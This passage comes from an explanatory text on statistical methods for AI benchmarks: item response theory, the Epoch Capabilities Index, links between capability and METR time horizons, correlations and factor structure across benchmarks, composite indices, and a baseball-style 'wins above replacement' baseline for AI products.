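When a model's ability θ equals a question's difficulty b, it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. A model with θ = 1 has an 88% chance on an easy question with b = −1, since 1 / (1 + e^−2) = 0.88. On a hard question with b = 2, its chance is 1 / (1 + e^1), or 27%. One more unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by e, about 2.7, on every question. Chess ratings use the same curve in smaller units, and one unit of θ equals about 174 Elo points.

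The two-parameter formula adds a discrimination, a, for each question:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

A question with a high value of a sharply separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. If a is 2 for both questions in the example, the model's chance of a correct answer rises to 98% on the easy one and falls to 12% on the hard one. If a is 0, every model has the same chance and the question doesn't help rank them. A negative value of a means stronger models do worse. Some versions add a third parameter for guessing, because even a very weak model gets about 25% on four-choice questions.

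### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The abilities and difficulties are both unknown at first. For the one-parameter formula, a computer can begin with rough guesses based on the models' scores. It holds the difficulties fixed and adjusts each model's ability until the formula predicts the number of right answers that model got. Then it holds the abilities fixed and adjusts each question's difficulty until the formula predicts the number of models that solved that question. It repeats the two steps until the values stop changing, which gives the values that make the observed table of marks most probable. The two-parameter version also has to estimate the discriminations.

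Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the analyst must choose a zero point, such as the average model. A model that answers everything correctly has no finite ability estimate, because a higher ability always fits its answers slightly better. Analysts usually solve this by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates toward the average, as shrinkage does.

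When all the models answer the same questions, the one-parameter formula gives the same ability estimate to any two models with the same number of right answers, even if one solved the hard questions and missed the easy ones. It therefore ranks the models in the same order as their percentage scores. The two-parameter formula can change the order because it weights each right answer by the question's discrimination, not its difficulty. A model that solves hard questions and misses easy ones fits either formula badly, and a tester should check whether it was trained on the hard ones.

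### Comparing models that took different tests

Difficulty matters most when models have answered different questions. Suppose that model A took only last year's edition of the invented benchmark, model B took only this year's, and model C took both:

| | Last year's 100 questions | This year's 100 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | – |
| Model B | – | 55% |
| Model C | 65% | 53% |

For simplicity, this example assumes that all questions within an edition are equally hard. A score of p then means that the model's ability exceeds the difficulty by ln(p / (1 − p)). Model C's ability is 0.62 above the difficulty of last year's questions and 0.12 above that of this year's. Its ability hasn't changed, so this year's questions must be 0.50 harder. With last year's difficulty set to zero, A has an ability of 0.41 and B has 0.20 + 0.50, or 0.70. Model B therefore has the higher ability despite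 its lower percentage.

B's lead of 0.29 is uncertain. On this scale the standard error of one score is 1/√(np(1 − p)), or about 0.20 for these models. The estimated difference in difficulty comes from two of C's scores and has a standard error of 0.29, so the standard error of B's lead is 0.41. If 20 models had taken both editions, the standard error of the difference in difficulty would fall to about 0.06, but that of B's lead would still be 0.29, as large as the lead.

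Leaked answers can distort the link. If C had seen last year's answers, its 65% would be too high, which would make this year's questions seem harder than they are and give B too much credit for its 55%. An analyst who linked several editions this way could mistake the effect of leaked answers for progress.

### Precision and faulty questions

The reliability coefficients described earlier give one figure for a whole group of models. With IRT, testers can calculate precision separately at each level of ability. A question contributes information equal to a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the model has an even chance of solving it. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. For 100 questions with b = 0 and a = 1:

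| Ability | Expected score | Standard error of the score | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 points | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 4.4 points | 0.23 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.1 points | 0.47 |

Near the top of the scale, the ability estimate is less than half as precise as in the middle, even though the percentage looks more precise.

The formula also helps to find faulty questions. Suppose that ten strong models each have an 88% chance of solving a question, and the grader marks all ten wrong. If their errors were independent, this would happen about once in 1.6 billion cases, so an error in the answer key is a more likely explanation. But Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistake, so all ten may in fact be wrong, and someone with the right expertise still has to read the question. The method also can't detect a fault that affects all questions alike,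 such as a harness that cuts every answer short, because the whole test would only appear harder.

### Shorter tests

A question that a model has a 95% chance of solving gives about a fifth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of solving. Discrimination (a) matters even more because the formula squares it, so 25 well-matched questions with a = 2 give as much information as 100 with a = 1.

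In tinyBenchmarks (2024), Felipe Maia Polo and colleagues used IRT to shorten existing benchmarks. They grouped similar questions, tested models on representatives of each group, and predicted the results on the rest. With 100 of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions, they could estimate a model's score on the full test with an average error of about 2 points. A random sample of 100 questions would give an average error of about 3.9 points for a model that scores near 60%.

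tinyBenchmarks gives every model the same 100 questions. An adaptive test instead chooses each question based on how the test-taker has done so far, as many computerized school exams do. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) applies this to language models, using published results to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination in advance. On MMLU, with one-fiftieth of the questions, this method gave more valid scores than random selection, and the scores fluctuated less between training steps. According to the paper, IRT improved the validity and the adaptive choice of questions made the scores steadier.

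Short tests depend heavily on those advance estimates. A program that selects the most discriminating questions will tend to pick ones whose estimated discrimination was high partly by luck (the winner's curse again), so the test will be less precise than it appears. One leaked answer also matters more among 50 questions than among 14,000. And if two models answer different questions, testers can't subtract one model's score from the other's on each question.

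### Putting benchmarks on one scale

IRT usually requires the mark for every question, which many developers don't publish. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided this requirement by treating each whole benchmark as if it were a single question. Their aim was to follow progress over years, although most benchmarks become too easy within months or a few years and few models have taken the same ones. They used the two-parameter formula with different letters:

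score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

- C_m is the capability of model m.
- D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, the capability at which a model would score 50%.
- α_b is the slope of benchmark b. It is high when the tasks are similar in difficulty, so that scores rise quickly once models reach that level.
- σ is the S-shaped curve σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores, because the benchmarks are linked only through models tested on several of them. They then chose the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimized the squared errors, with a small penalty on extreme values. They fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

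On this scale, GPT-4, from March 2023, has a capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 at its high setting has 2.65. The formula predicts that they would score 83% and 93% on WinoGrande, only 10 points apart. On a hypothetical harder benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, it predicts 23% and 88%. The same difference in capability can produce a small gap on one benchmark and a large one on another.

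To test the formula, Ho and colleagues hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest. The predictions accounted for 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. An error of that size allows a rough estimate of a model's score on a new benchmark, but is far too large to separate the leading models. Part of the 86% comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard. On individual benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted formula accounted for 71% of the variance on average.

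Dropping benchmarks at random barely changed the rate of progress at the frontier. The median across 100 trials was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks that major developers cite in their announcements with ones they don't, to check whether developers had trained toward the cited ones. Capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the cited benchmarks, a difference that equals less than three months of progress and could be due to chance.

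### Capability and time horizons

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes successfully half the time. Its tasks mostly involve software. Ho and colleagues fitted a line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and checked it on the others. The R² was .85, and the resulting formula is:

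time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

This gives a time horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 3 hours for GPT-5. Each extra 0.19 units of capability doubles the time horizon, so if capability grows by 0.55 units a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

Combining benchmarks predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, had an R² of .75, and the median over the 18 benchmarks with enough data was .62. FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, reached .97, but with only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average time horizon for every model. That is odd for a programming test and suggests that these comparisons are unstable with so few models. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so two measures can correlate strongly across several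 years of releases and still rank different models first among this year's releases.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results arrive. It rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. One unit on the original paper's scale equals about 24 ECI points. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI score.

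Epoch AI published these values from data of 1 September 2026:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
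| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

The top three models are within 1.4 points of each other, with intervals about 6 points wide, so their order is uncertain. Scores are much less precise at the bottom of the scale. The interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small 2023 model with an ECI of 54, runs from 33 to 72 because few benchmarks are easy enough to measure it well.

The record has since risen. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. GPT-5.6 Sol had moved up to 162. Epoch fits all the values together, so a model's ECI can shift slightly when results for other models come in. Later still, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that these two newer models had taken the top two places.

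*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, reports that Anthropic also used a version of the method in its risk evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, combining internal and public benchmarks to track the pace of progress.

### Where the assumptions fail

The formulas assume that a single number describes each model's ability, which is only roughly true. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by two points on the general index, but Lee reports that Fable leads by 167 to 164 on software benchmarks. Astra's ECI on mathematics alone is 170, meaning that it does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a model with a general ECI of 170 should. The general ranking therefore depends on the mix of benchmarks, and adding several new programming tests could put Fable ahead even if neither model changed. Ho and colleagues similarly found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench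 Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test of recognizing places from pictures.

IRT also assumes that once ability is known, success on one question doesn't help predict success on another. Questions built from the same template violate this assumption, so the estimates look more precise than they are. The formula also overstates the discrimination of related questions, because their results are so strongly correlated, and gives them too much weight. Ho and colleagues point out a similar problem with whole benchmarks, where splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence. Their method also gives every score equal weight, so a result on a few dozen problems counts as much as one on thousands.

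A third difficulty is that estimating discrimination takes many models. On the invented benchmark, the standard deviation of true scores is 6.3 points, so a model one standard deviation above average has about a 66% chance on a typical question instead of 60%. If we set the standard deviation of ability to 1, this corresponds to a discrimination of about 0.26. With 20 models, even if we knew their abilities exactly, each question's estimated discrimination would have a standard error of about 0.46, too large for us to tell a good question from one with the wrong answer in the key. Reducing the standard error to 0.10 would take over 400 models. The one-parameter formula needs fewer because we estimate only each question's difficulty, but it assumes that all questions discriminate equally well.

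Ho and colleagues had only about 35 scores per benchmark, but a score averaged over many questions is much less noisy than a single right or wrong answer. Their estimates are weakest for the newest and hardest benchmarks, where most models score near zero and the curve is almost flat. They warn that the fit probably exaggerates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

Results from related models are not independent. If the data include many modified copies of one base model, a question that happens to confuse that model will seem hard in general. Different questions may also be hard for new models. Many older models failed at long arithmetic, but reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, have little trouble with it. A short test calibrated on older models could therefore contain the wrong questions for newer ones.

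The choice of which models are tested on which benchmarks isn't random either. Developers may report only flattering scores, which would make their models look more capable and the benchmarks easier. Epoch AI tries to limit this by running some tests itself and taking results from independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, optimize more for benchmarks than other developers do. If so, the ECI would understate how far those models are behind closed models.

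### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Since late 2024 the record ECI has risen in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizons have curved steeply upward. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, time horizon is roughly an exponential function of ECI, so the two graphs show much the same progress. Critics of such graphs conclude that neither shape shows how fast AI is really improving. They accept that the scales can rank models sensibly, but deny that a rise in ECI from 140 to 150 must be as large an improvement as one from 130 to 140.

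If a benchmark is scored as an ordinary percentage and 30 of its 100 tasks depend on the same skill, a model that acquires that skill may jump 30 points. The size of the jump reflects how many such tasks the makers included.

The ECI avoids this problem by estimating difficulty, but the distances between its scores depend on the S-shaped curve it uses. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the step from 50% to 88% is 2.0 units and the step from 88% to 98% is 1.9. With a straight line, the second step would be about a quarter of the first. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line, cut off at 0% and 100%, and it predicted hidden scores as well as the curve did (R² of .868 against .864), so the data can't show which distances are right.

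Better data wouldn't settle it either. Replace each capability C with c = e^C and each difficulty D with d = e^D, and rewrite the formula as:

score = c^α / (c^α + d^α)

Every predicted score is the same on both scales, but a frontier that rose by a steady 0.55 units a year on the old scale grows by 73% a year on the new one. Benchmark results therefore cannot determine whether progress is linear or exponential.

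Time horizons have a natural unit, minutes, but this doesn't make them a measure of ability. If ability were proportional to minutes, each doubling of the time horizon would be as large a gain as all earlier progress combined. Few people would say that a model released four months after its predecessor had made such a large gain. People also take far longer on tasks that are a little too hard for them, so time may exaggerate differences in skill.

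Epoch AI says that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is linear in the sense that a 10-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI, and that a single score is meaningful only when compared with another. As long as the S-shaped curve fits, each extra ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor. This gives the scale a definite unit of benchmark success, but it doesn't show that equal steps are equally useful or equally hard to achieve.

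Ho and colleagues reply that many uses of the scores don't need an intuitive unit. For example, an analyst can compare models with the same score to estimate how much less computing power developers need each year to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that this requirement falls about sixfold a year, though the uncertainty range is very wide.

The dispute matters most for claims that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began growing 40% faster that October. A change of units could create or remove a gradual acceleration, as the exponential example shows. A sudden acceleration is harder to attribute to the choice of units, because models released just before and just after the break have almost the same capability. A smooth change of units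 therefore multiplies the slopes on both sides of the break by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged.

But the measuring scale may have changed abruptly. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where the new reasoning models were strongest. If these tests separated the new models more sharply than older tests would have, steady progress could look like a sudden acceleration. METR's suite also combines very short tasks with longer ones, so a similar effect could appear there, and the two measures may not be independent evidence. The detection method adds uncertainty too. When Ho and colleagues tested theirs on simulated data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average.

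For many purposes, people can avoid the question of units by converting the index back into scores. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that shows the expected score at each ECI. A buyer can use the curve to predict whether a model with an ECI of 160 should solve 40% or 80% of the benchmark's tasks, then test the prediction by running the model on them.

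## Overlap between benchmarks and composite scores

When Google released Gemini 3, it published a table showing the model leading on nineteen benchmarks. If those benchmarks rank models in much the same order, the table provides far less evidence than nineteen independent results would. Readers of such tables need to know how much information each additional benchmark adds, and whether a single combined score would be as informative.

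### How closely benchmarks agree

Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation between every pair of 17 benchmarks in its database (15 by another count in the same analysis). A rank correlation compares only the order of the models, so it doesn't matter if one benchmark's scores bunch near 100%. The median correlation was .73 across all pairs, .79 for pairs from the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and .68 for pairs from different categories. If scores follow bell curves, two benchmarks from the same category rank about 20% of model pairs in opposite orders, and two from different categories about 25%. A coding test therefore predicts a model's rank on a mathematics test almost as well as another mathematics test does.

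*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports similar agreement in a July 2026 snapshot of newer models. It used 12 benchmarks that the testing company Artificial Analysis runs the same way on every model, and the mean rank correlation between them was .79. The four benchmarks that imitate paid work correlated with the academic tests almost as strongly as with one another.

These figures depend on which models are in the comparison. Epoch AI's data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any test would put those two in the right order. Data on Fiction.liveBench cover only models released since December 2024, whose order benchmarks can more easily disagree on. Some pairs of benchmarks shared only five models, too few for a precise correlation.

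Random error, by contrast, lowers the correlations. Even two editions of the invented benchmark would be expected to correlate at only .625, so a low correlation between two short benchmarks may come from chance rather than from a difference in what they measure.

A benchmark that correlates at .73 with one other has an independence of 1 − .73², or .47, under the independence formula. Adding more benchmarks to the comparison lowers that figure. Zhu predicted models' scores on each of the four work benchmarks from their average on the other eleven, which accounted for 77% of the variance. Replacing the average with three separate factor scores raised this to 81%. The gain was about as large for the academic benchmarks, but with prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the factor scores predicted less well than the average. A twelfth benchmark seems to add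 a little information, though part of the variance that the other eleven leave unexplained is chance.

### How little averaging can help

Averaging several benchmarks should cancel some of their errors, but only if the errors differ. Suppose a buyer treats each benchmark score as an estimate of how well a model will do a particular job, and each estimate is typically off by 5 points. If the errors of k benchmarks correlate with one another at r, the typical error of their average is:

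5 × √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

| Benchmarks averaged | Unrelated errors | Errors correlated at .73 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 2 | 3.5 points | 4.7 points |
| 5 | 2.2 points | 4.4 points |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |

In the right column, the error stays above 5 × √.73, or about 4.3 points, however many benchmarks are combined. Two benchmarks with unrelated errors produce a smaller error than twenty that overlap this much.

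Epoch AI's .73 is a correlation between scores, which need not equal the correlation between errors. If two benchmarks agree because both measure an ability that the job requires, their agreement doesn't come from shared error. But many benchmarks consist of short, self-contained questions with one right answer. If a model is unusually good at such questions, its scores on all these benchmarks will overstate how well it would do a messier job, and adding another benchmark of the same kind won't correct this.

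### What factor analysis does

In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general intelligence lay behind them all. Factor analysis, which grew out of this idea, is a way to explain a table of correlations by a few hidden quantities called factors. With one factor, the formula for each benchmark is:

score = loading × factor + a part specific to that benchmark

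If the scores and the factor are scaled to have a variance of 1, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings. Benchmarks with loadings of .9, .9 and .8 should have correlations of .81, .72 and .72. An analyst estimates the loadings from the correlations. If two benchmarks with loadings of .8 correlate at .90 instead of the expected .64, they must share something besides the factor, and the analyst may add a second one.

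Principal component analysis is a similar method. It finds the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that captures the most variance, then a second sum uncorrelated with the first, and so on. It doesn't separate out the variance specific to each benchmark, so quirks such as an unusual answer format can end up in the components.

The first component is usually large. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it accounted for 90% of the variance among 19 models on five benchmarks, compared with 40% to 60% for typical sets of human mental tests. But this percentage depends mostly on the average correlation between benchmarks. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k of the variance. For Zhu's 12 benchmarks and a correlation of .79, the formula gives 81%, close to the 79% Zhu found. A large first component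 therefore adds no evidence of a general ability beyond the correlations themselves.

Researchers disagree on how many factors come after the first. Zhu found no need for a second, while earlier studies that Zhu reviews found three factors for 29 models and eight for 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements to changing groups of models and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task. The number of factors also depends on the rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu used a strict rule, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random numbers would usually produce.

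### A general ability or a by-product

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons for a dominant first component, and benchmark scores would look much the same under either. In the "deep" case, one underlying ability governs performance on many unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model on all of them. In the "contingent" case, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

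The essay finds weak evidence for the contingent case in the second component, which was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it did well at operating computers and poorly at vision and the hardest mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and multi-step tasks, and the benefit apparently did not extend to advanced mathematics. Epoch AI suggests that developers' heavy investment in specialized training data may be stronger evidence.

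Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and that developers build each model to beat its predecessors on known benchmarks. Either could make scores rise together without a shared ability. Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell from 92% among models of 2023 and early 2024 to 64% after reasoning models arrived, but this is very weak evidence that models are becoming more specialized. The later group had only four models, and with four models and four benchmarks, random numbers would give a first component with a share of about 60% on average.

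Model size may also explain some of the overlap. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analyzed 4,395 freely downloadable models on 19 sets of questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language puzzles. The mean rank correlation between the sets was .64. It fell to .48 after Kearns removed the part of each score that the number of parameters predicted. In an ordinary factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and size accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor.

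Kearns concludes that the dominant factor is a proxy for size, and proposes a "structured capabilities model" that separates capability from size. In it, an AI model's size influences several capabilities, which produce its scores, with some error specific to each benchmark. The proposal combines two older methods. Latent-factor models account for this error but ignore size. Observational scaling laws use principal components to predict performance on other tasks, but don't account separately for error in each benchmark.

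The new model fitted better than the latent-factor model on criteria that penalize complexity, but slightly worse on those that measure only closeness of fit. The dominant factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36% of the shared variance. But Kearns had also applied an S-shaped transformation to the scores. With that transformation and no information about size, the split was nearly the same (41% and 37%), so it doesn't show that the original factor was only size.

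To compare the new model with scaling laws, Kearns hid one set of questions at a time, fitted each method to the lowest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for a prediction from size alone. The new model was more accurate on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .64), and about 70% of the average improvement came from a single set. The difference between size alone and the two methods that used other scores was clearer. Size alone predicted much worse, so the benchmarks have more in common than the effect of the number of parameters.

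Controlling for size also can't show whether the shared part is a real ability. Height explains much of the difference in rebounds between basketball players, but a tall player's rebounds still count. If larger models really are better at most tasks, subtracting the effect of size also removes real ability.

The same applies to release date, which accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's first factor. Removing it lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6% in a three-factor analysis. The 95% interval for the drop ran from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Still, benchmarks should agree less on models released in the same month than the headline correlations suggest.

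### Giving every model the same preparation

Developers rarely disclose their training data, so an analyst can't subtract its effect the way Kearns subtracted the effect of size. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025) addressed this with an experiment in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They first tested 61 downloadable models on 24 benchmarks without further training. Then they trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark on up to 50,000 practice examples, using the same procedure for all 1,464 copies, and tested each copy on separate questions.

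Kendall's tau measures agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Its average rose from .52 to .76 after the extra training. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks agreed on an average of 76% of model pairs before the training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer choices, had been the outlier, and its average agreement with the others rose from .23 to .74. The share of variance explained by the first principal component rose from 70% to 86%.

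Much of the original disagreement between benchmarks therefore seems to come from unequal preparation. One model may have trained on many examples of a certain kind of question and another on few, so their order depends on the benchmark. After equal preparation, the benchmarks rank the models in mostly the same order.

Another result makes it less likely that the extra training created this agreement artificially. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none had seen in training. Among models not yet trained to follow instructions, the ranking on this measure before the extra training agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after it (tau = .78). The benchmark rankings apparently reflect something the models already had before that training.

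The models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference. Once all the models are equally prepared, large ones unsurprisingly beat small ones on nearly every benchmark. The benchmarks' rankings could agree much less among models of similar size. Most of the benchmarks were multiple-choice tests, not long tasks with tools.

The experiment also can't rank models as customers receive them. If one model has been trained on spreadsheet tasks and another hasn't, a company that needs spreadsheets done now should choose the first, even if the second would do better after training. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend their method alongside ordinary testing, mainly for people who plan to train a model further. Many commercial developers don't easily allow such training, and many newer benchmarks come without practice examples.

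### Wins above replacement

Baseball statistics also often overlap, and analysts combine them into Wins Above Replacement (WAR), the number of wins a player adds compared with a readily available substitute. *WAC* (Stancil, 2026), an essay about AI products, describes that substitute as an average player whom the team could call up from the minor leagues.

Analysts first convert a player's actions into runs, using records of how many runs teams scored after each kind of event. A home run adds about 1.4 runs compared with an average plate appearance, and a walk adds about 0.3. They correct for the ballpark and league, add runs for fielding and baserunning, and adjust for the difficulty of the player's position. Then they add the difference in runs between an average player and a replacement, and divide the total by the number of extra runs it takes to win one more game, usually about ten.

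Suppose a batter's hitting was worth 25 runs more than average and his fielding 5 runs more. Over a full season, a replacement would have been about 20 runs worse than average. The player was therefore worth 50 runs more than a replacement, or 5 wins.

The baseline matters because average players are valuable. A player who is exactly average all season is worth nothing when measured against the average, but if he got hurt, his team would have to use the substitute and would lose about two more games.

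The FanGraphs and Baseball-Reference versions of WAR both count a player's contribution in wins, but they measure its components differently. For pitchers, FanGraphs relies mainly on strikeouts, walks and home runs, which fielders hardly affect. Baseball-Reference starts with the runs a pitcher actually allowed and corrects for the quality of the fielders. A pitcher who was lucky on balls in play will therefore usually look better on Baseball-Reference.

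### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely quoted composite for AI models. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives a quarter of the weight to each of four categories:

| Category | Evaluation | Weight | Tasks or questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (office projects) | 15% | 91 |
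| | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 132 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | 66 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 70 |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts and false answers) | 15% | 3,000 |
| | HLE-Diamond (reasoning and knowledge) | 10% | 1,000 |

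In November 2026, the company's page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* listed that model's score as 65. Mistral Large 4 scored 26.0 at the start of that month, according to Raschka (2026), who adds the index to an online gallery of model designs.

Artificial Analysis publishes error margins for some individual evaluations. In its *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 at the "high" setting scores 1676 on one rating scale, with a margin of 11 points below and 12 above. Kimi K3.1 Pro is one place lower with 1672, well inside that margin.

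We can estimate the index's standard error from the number of tasks in each evaluation, leaving out AA-Briefcase because it has a rating instead of a percentage. If the other eight evaluations are random samples of independent tasks, and a model scores about 50% on each, the standard error is up to 1.5 points. The two Terminal-Bench tests, FrontierCode and CritPt have only 308 tasks between them but account for about 95% of the error variance. The 4,000 questions in the general category contribute about 2%. A lead of 2 points on the index is therefore weak evidence that one model would beat another on new tasks of the same kinds.

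Scores from different versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index are not comparable. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 replaced easier tests in January 2026. By November, none of the evaluations in version 4.0 remained in its original form. Claude Opus 5 led with 63 in August, when Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 4.1.1, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 three months later. The two-point difference does not show how much AI improved in that time, because the two models were scored on largely different tests.

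The weights can also decide the order of close rivals. Version 4.1, from June, gave 34% to tasks done by agents, 24% each to coding and science, and 18% to general questions. Suppose two models have these category scores:

| | Agents or knowledge work | Coding | Science | General | June weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 50 | 40 | 51.6 | 50.0 |
| Model B | 48 | 50 | 50 | 54 | 50.0 | 50.5 |

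Model A ranks first under the June weights, but model B ranks first under equal weights. Because the benchmarks overlap heavily, changing the weights rarely moves a weak model past a strong one, but it can easily reorder the leaders.

The stated weights don't fully determine how much each evaluation matters either. An evaluation on which all models score between 45% and 55% hardly affects their order, even with a large weight. AA-Briefcase has a weight of 15%. Artificial Analysis converts its rating to a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000, so a 100-point lead in the rating adds 0.75 points to the index. Dividing by 1,000 would double that effect without changing the weight.

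WAR avoids these problems because every component is already measured in runs. AI developers and buyers have no agreed equivalent of wins. They could count money earned, hours saved or errors avoided, but the value of each depends on who is using the model.

Some newer indices try to base their weights on real work. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, medicine and finance, and weights each capability by how often it appears in real tasks. In the finance index, multi-step work with tools counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%. But WAR uses the value of each event as well as its frequency. Home runs are much rarer than singles, but analysts give each one about three times the value. A finance department may check for fraud less often than it formats reports, but one missed fraud could cost more than a year of badly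 formatted reports.

### Scoring products against a general agent

Stancil proposes borrowing WAR's replacement-player baseline for AI products. The baseline would be a general agent such as Claude Code or Codex, connected to a company's files and software. Stancil calls any such agent C* and thinks every AI product will have to answer "how much are you worth above C*?" The essay offers no formula or test results.

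Many customers judge a product against what they already have. Stancil's company built a benchmark for data-analysis tools and found that nobody cared about the scores or which model came first. People wanted to know whether a product was better than the system they had built themselves over the previous two weeks. Similarly, a specialized legal assistant that solves 80% of its test cases is a poor purchase if the agent the firm already pays for solves 82%.

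Measuring a product against a general agent is difficult because the baseline changes when the agent is updated. Suppose the product solves 68 of 100 tasks and the agent solves 60, so the product is worth 8 more tasks. If an update raises the agent's score to 70, the product's value falls to −2, although the product has not changed. Such updates may be frequent, since Stancil cites a count of 62 new models in 126 days. Baseball analysts can reset their baseline every season because each game produces exactly one win, which fixes the total that all teams share, but AI has no such fixed total.

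Testers could freeze the baseline by naming a particular agent and date. Artificial Analysis does something similar with AA-Briefcase by fixing one setting of GPT-5.5 at a rating of 1000. A frozen baseline keeps scores comparable over time, but after a year few customers would still consider that agent their alternative.

The result also depends on each customer's setting, a problem that Stancil raises but doesn't solve. A general agent may do very well in a company with tidy records and good instructions, and badly in one where the important information is in old emails. The same product could complete 15 more tasks than the agent in the second company and no more than the agent in the first. Baseball analysts can correct a batter's record for his ballpark because many players bat there. Few AI products go through comparable trials in the same company, so there is little data to estimate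 a similar correction.

Stancil's comparison with hiring suggests a test that each company could run itself. Some employers have replaced puzzle interviews with paid trials of two to five days on a real project. A company could likewise try a product and the agent it already uses on the same sample of its own tasks, and compare the results task by task. The difference would apply only to that company and those versions, so a public leaderboard couldn't simply combine it with results from elsewhere.

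## Predicting performance in real work

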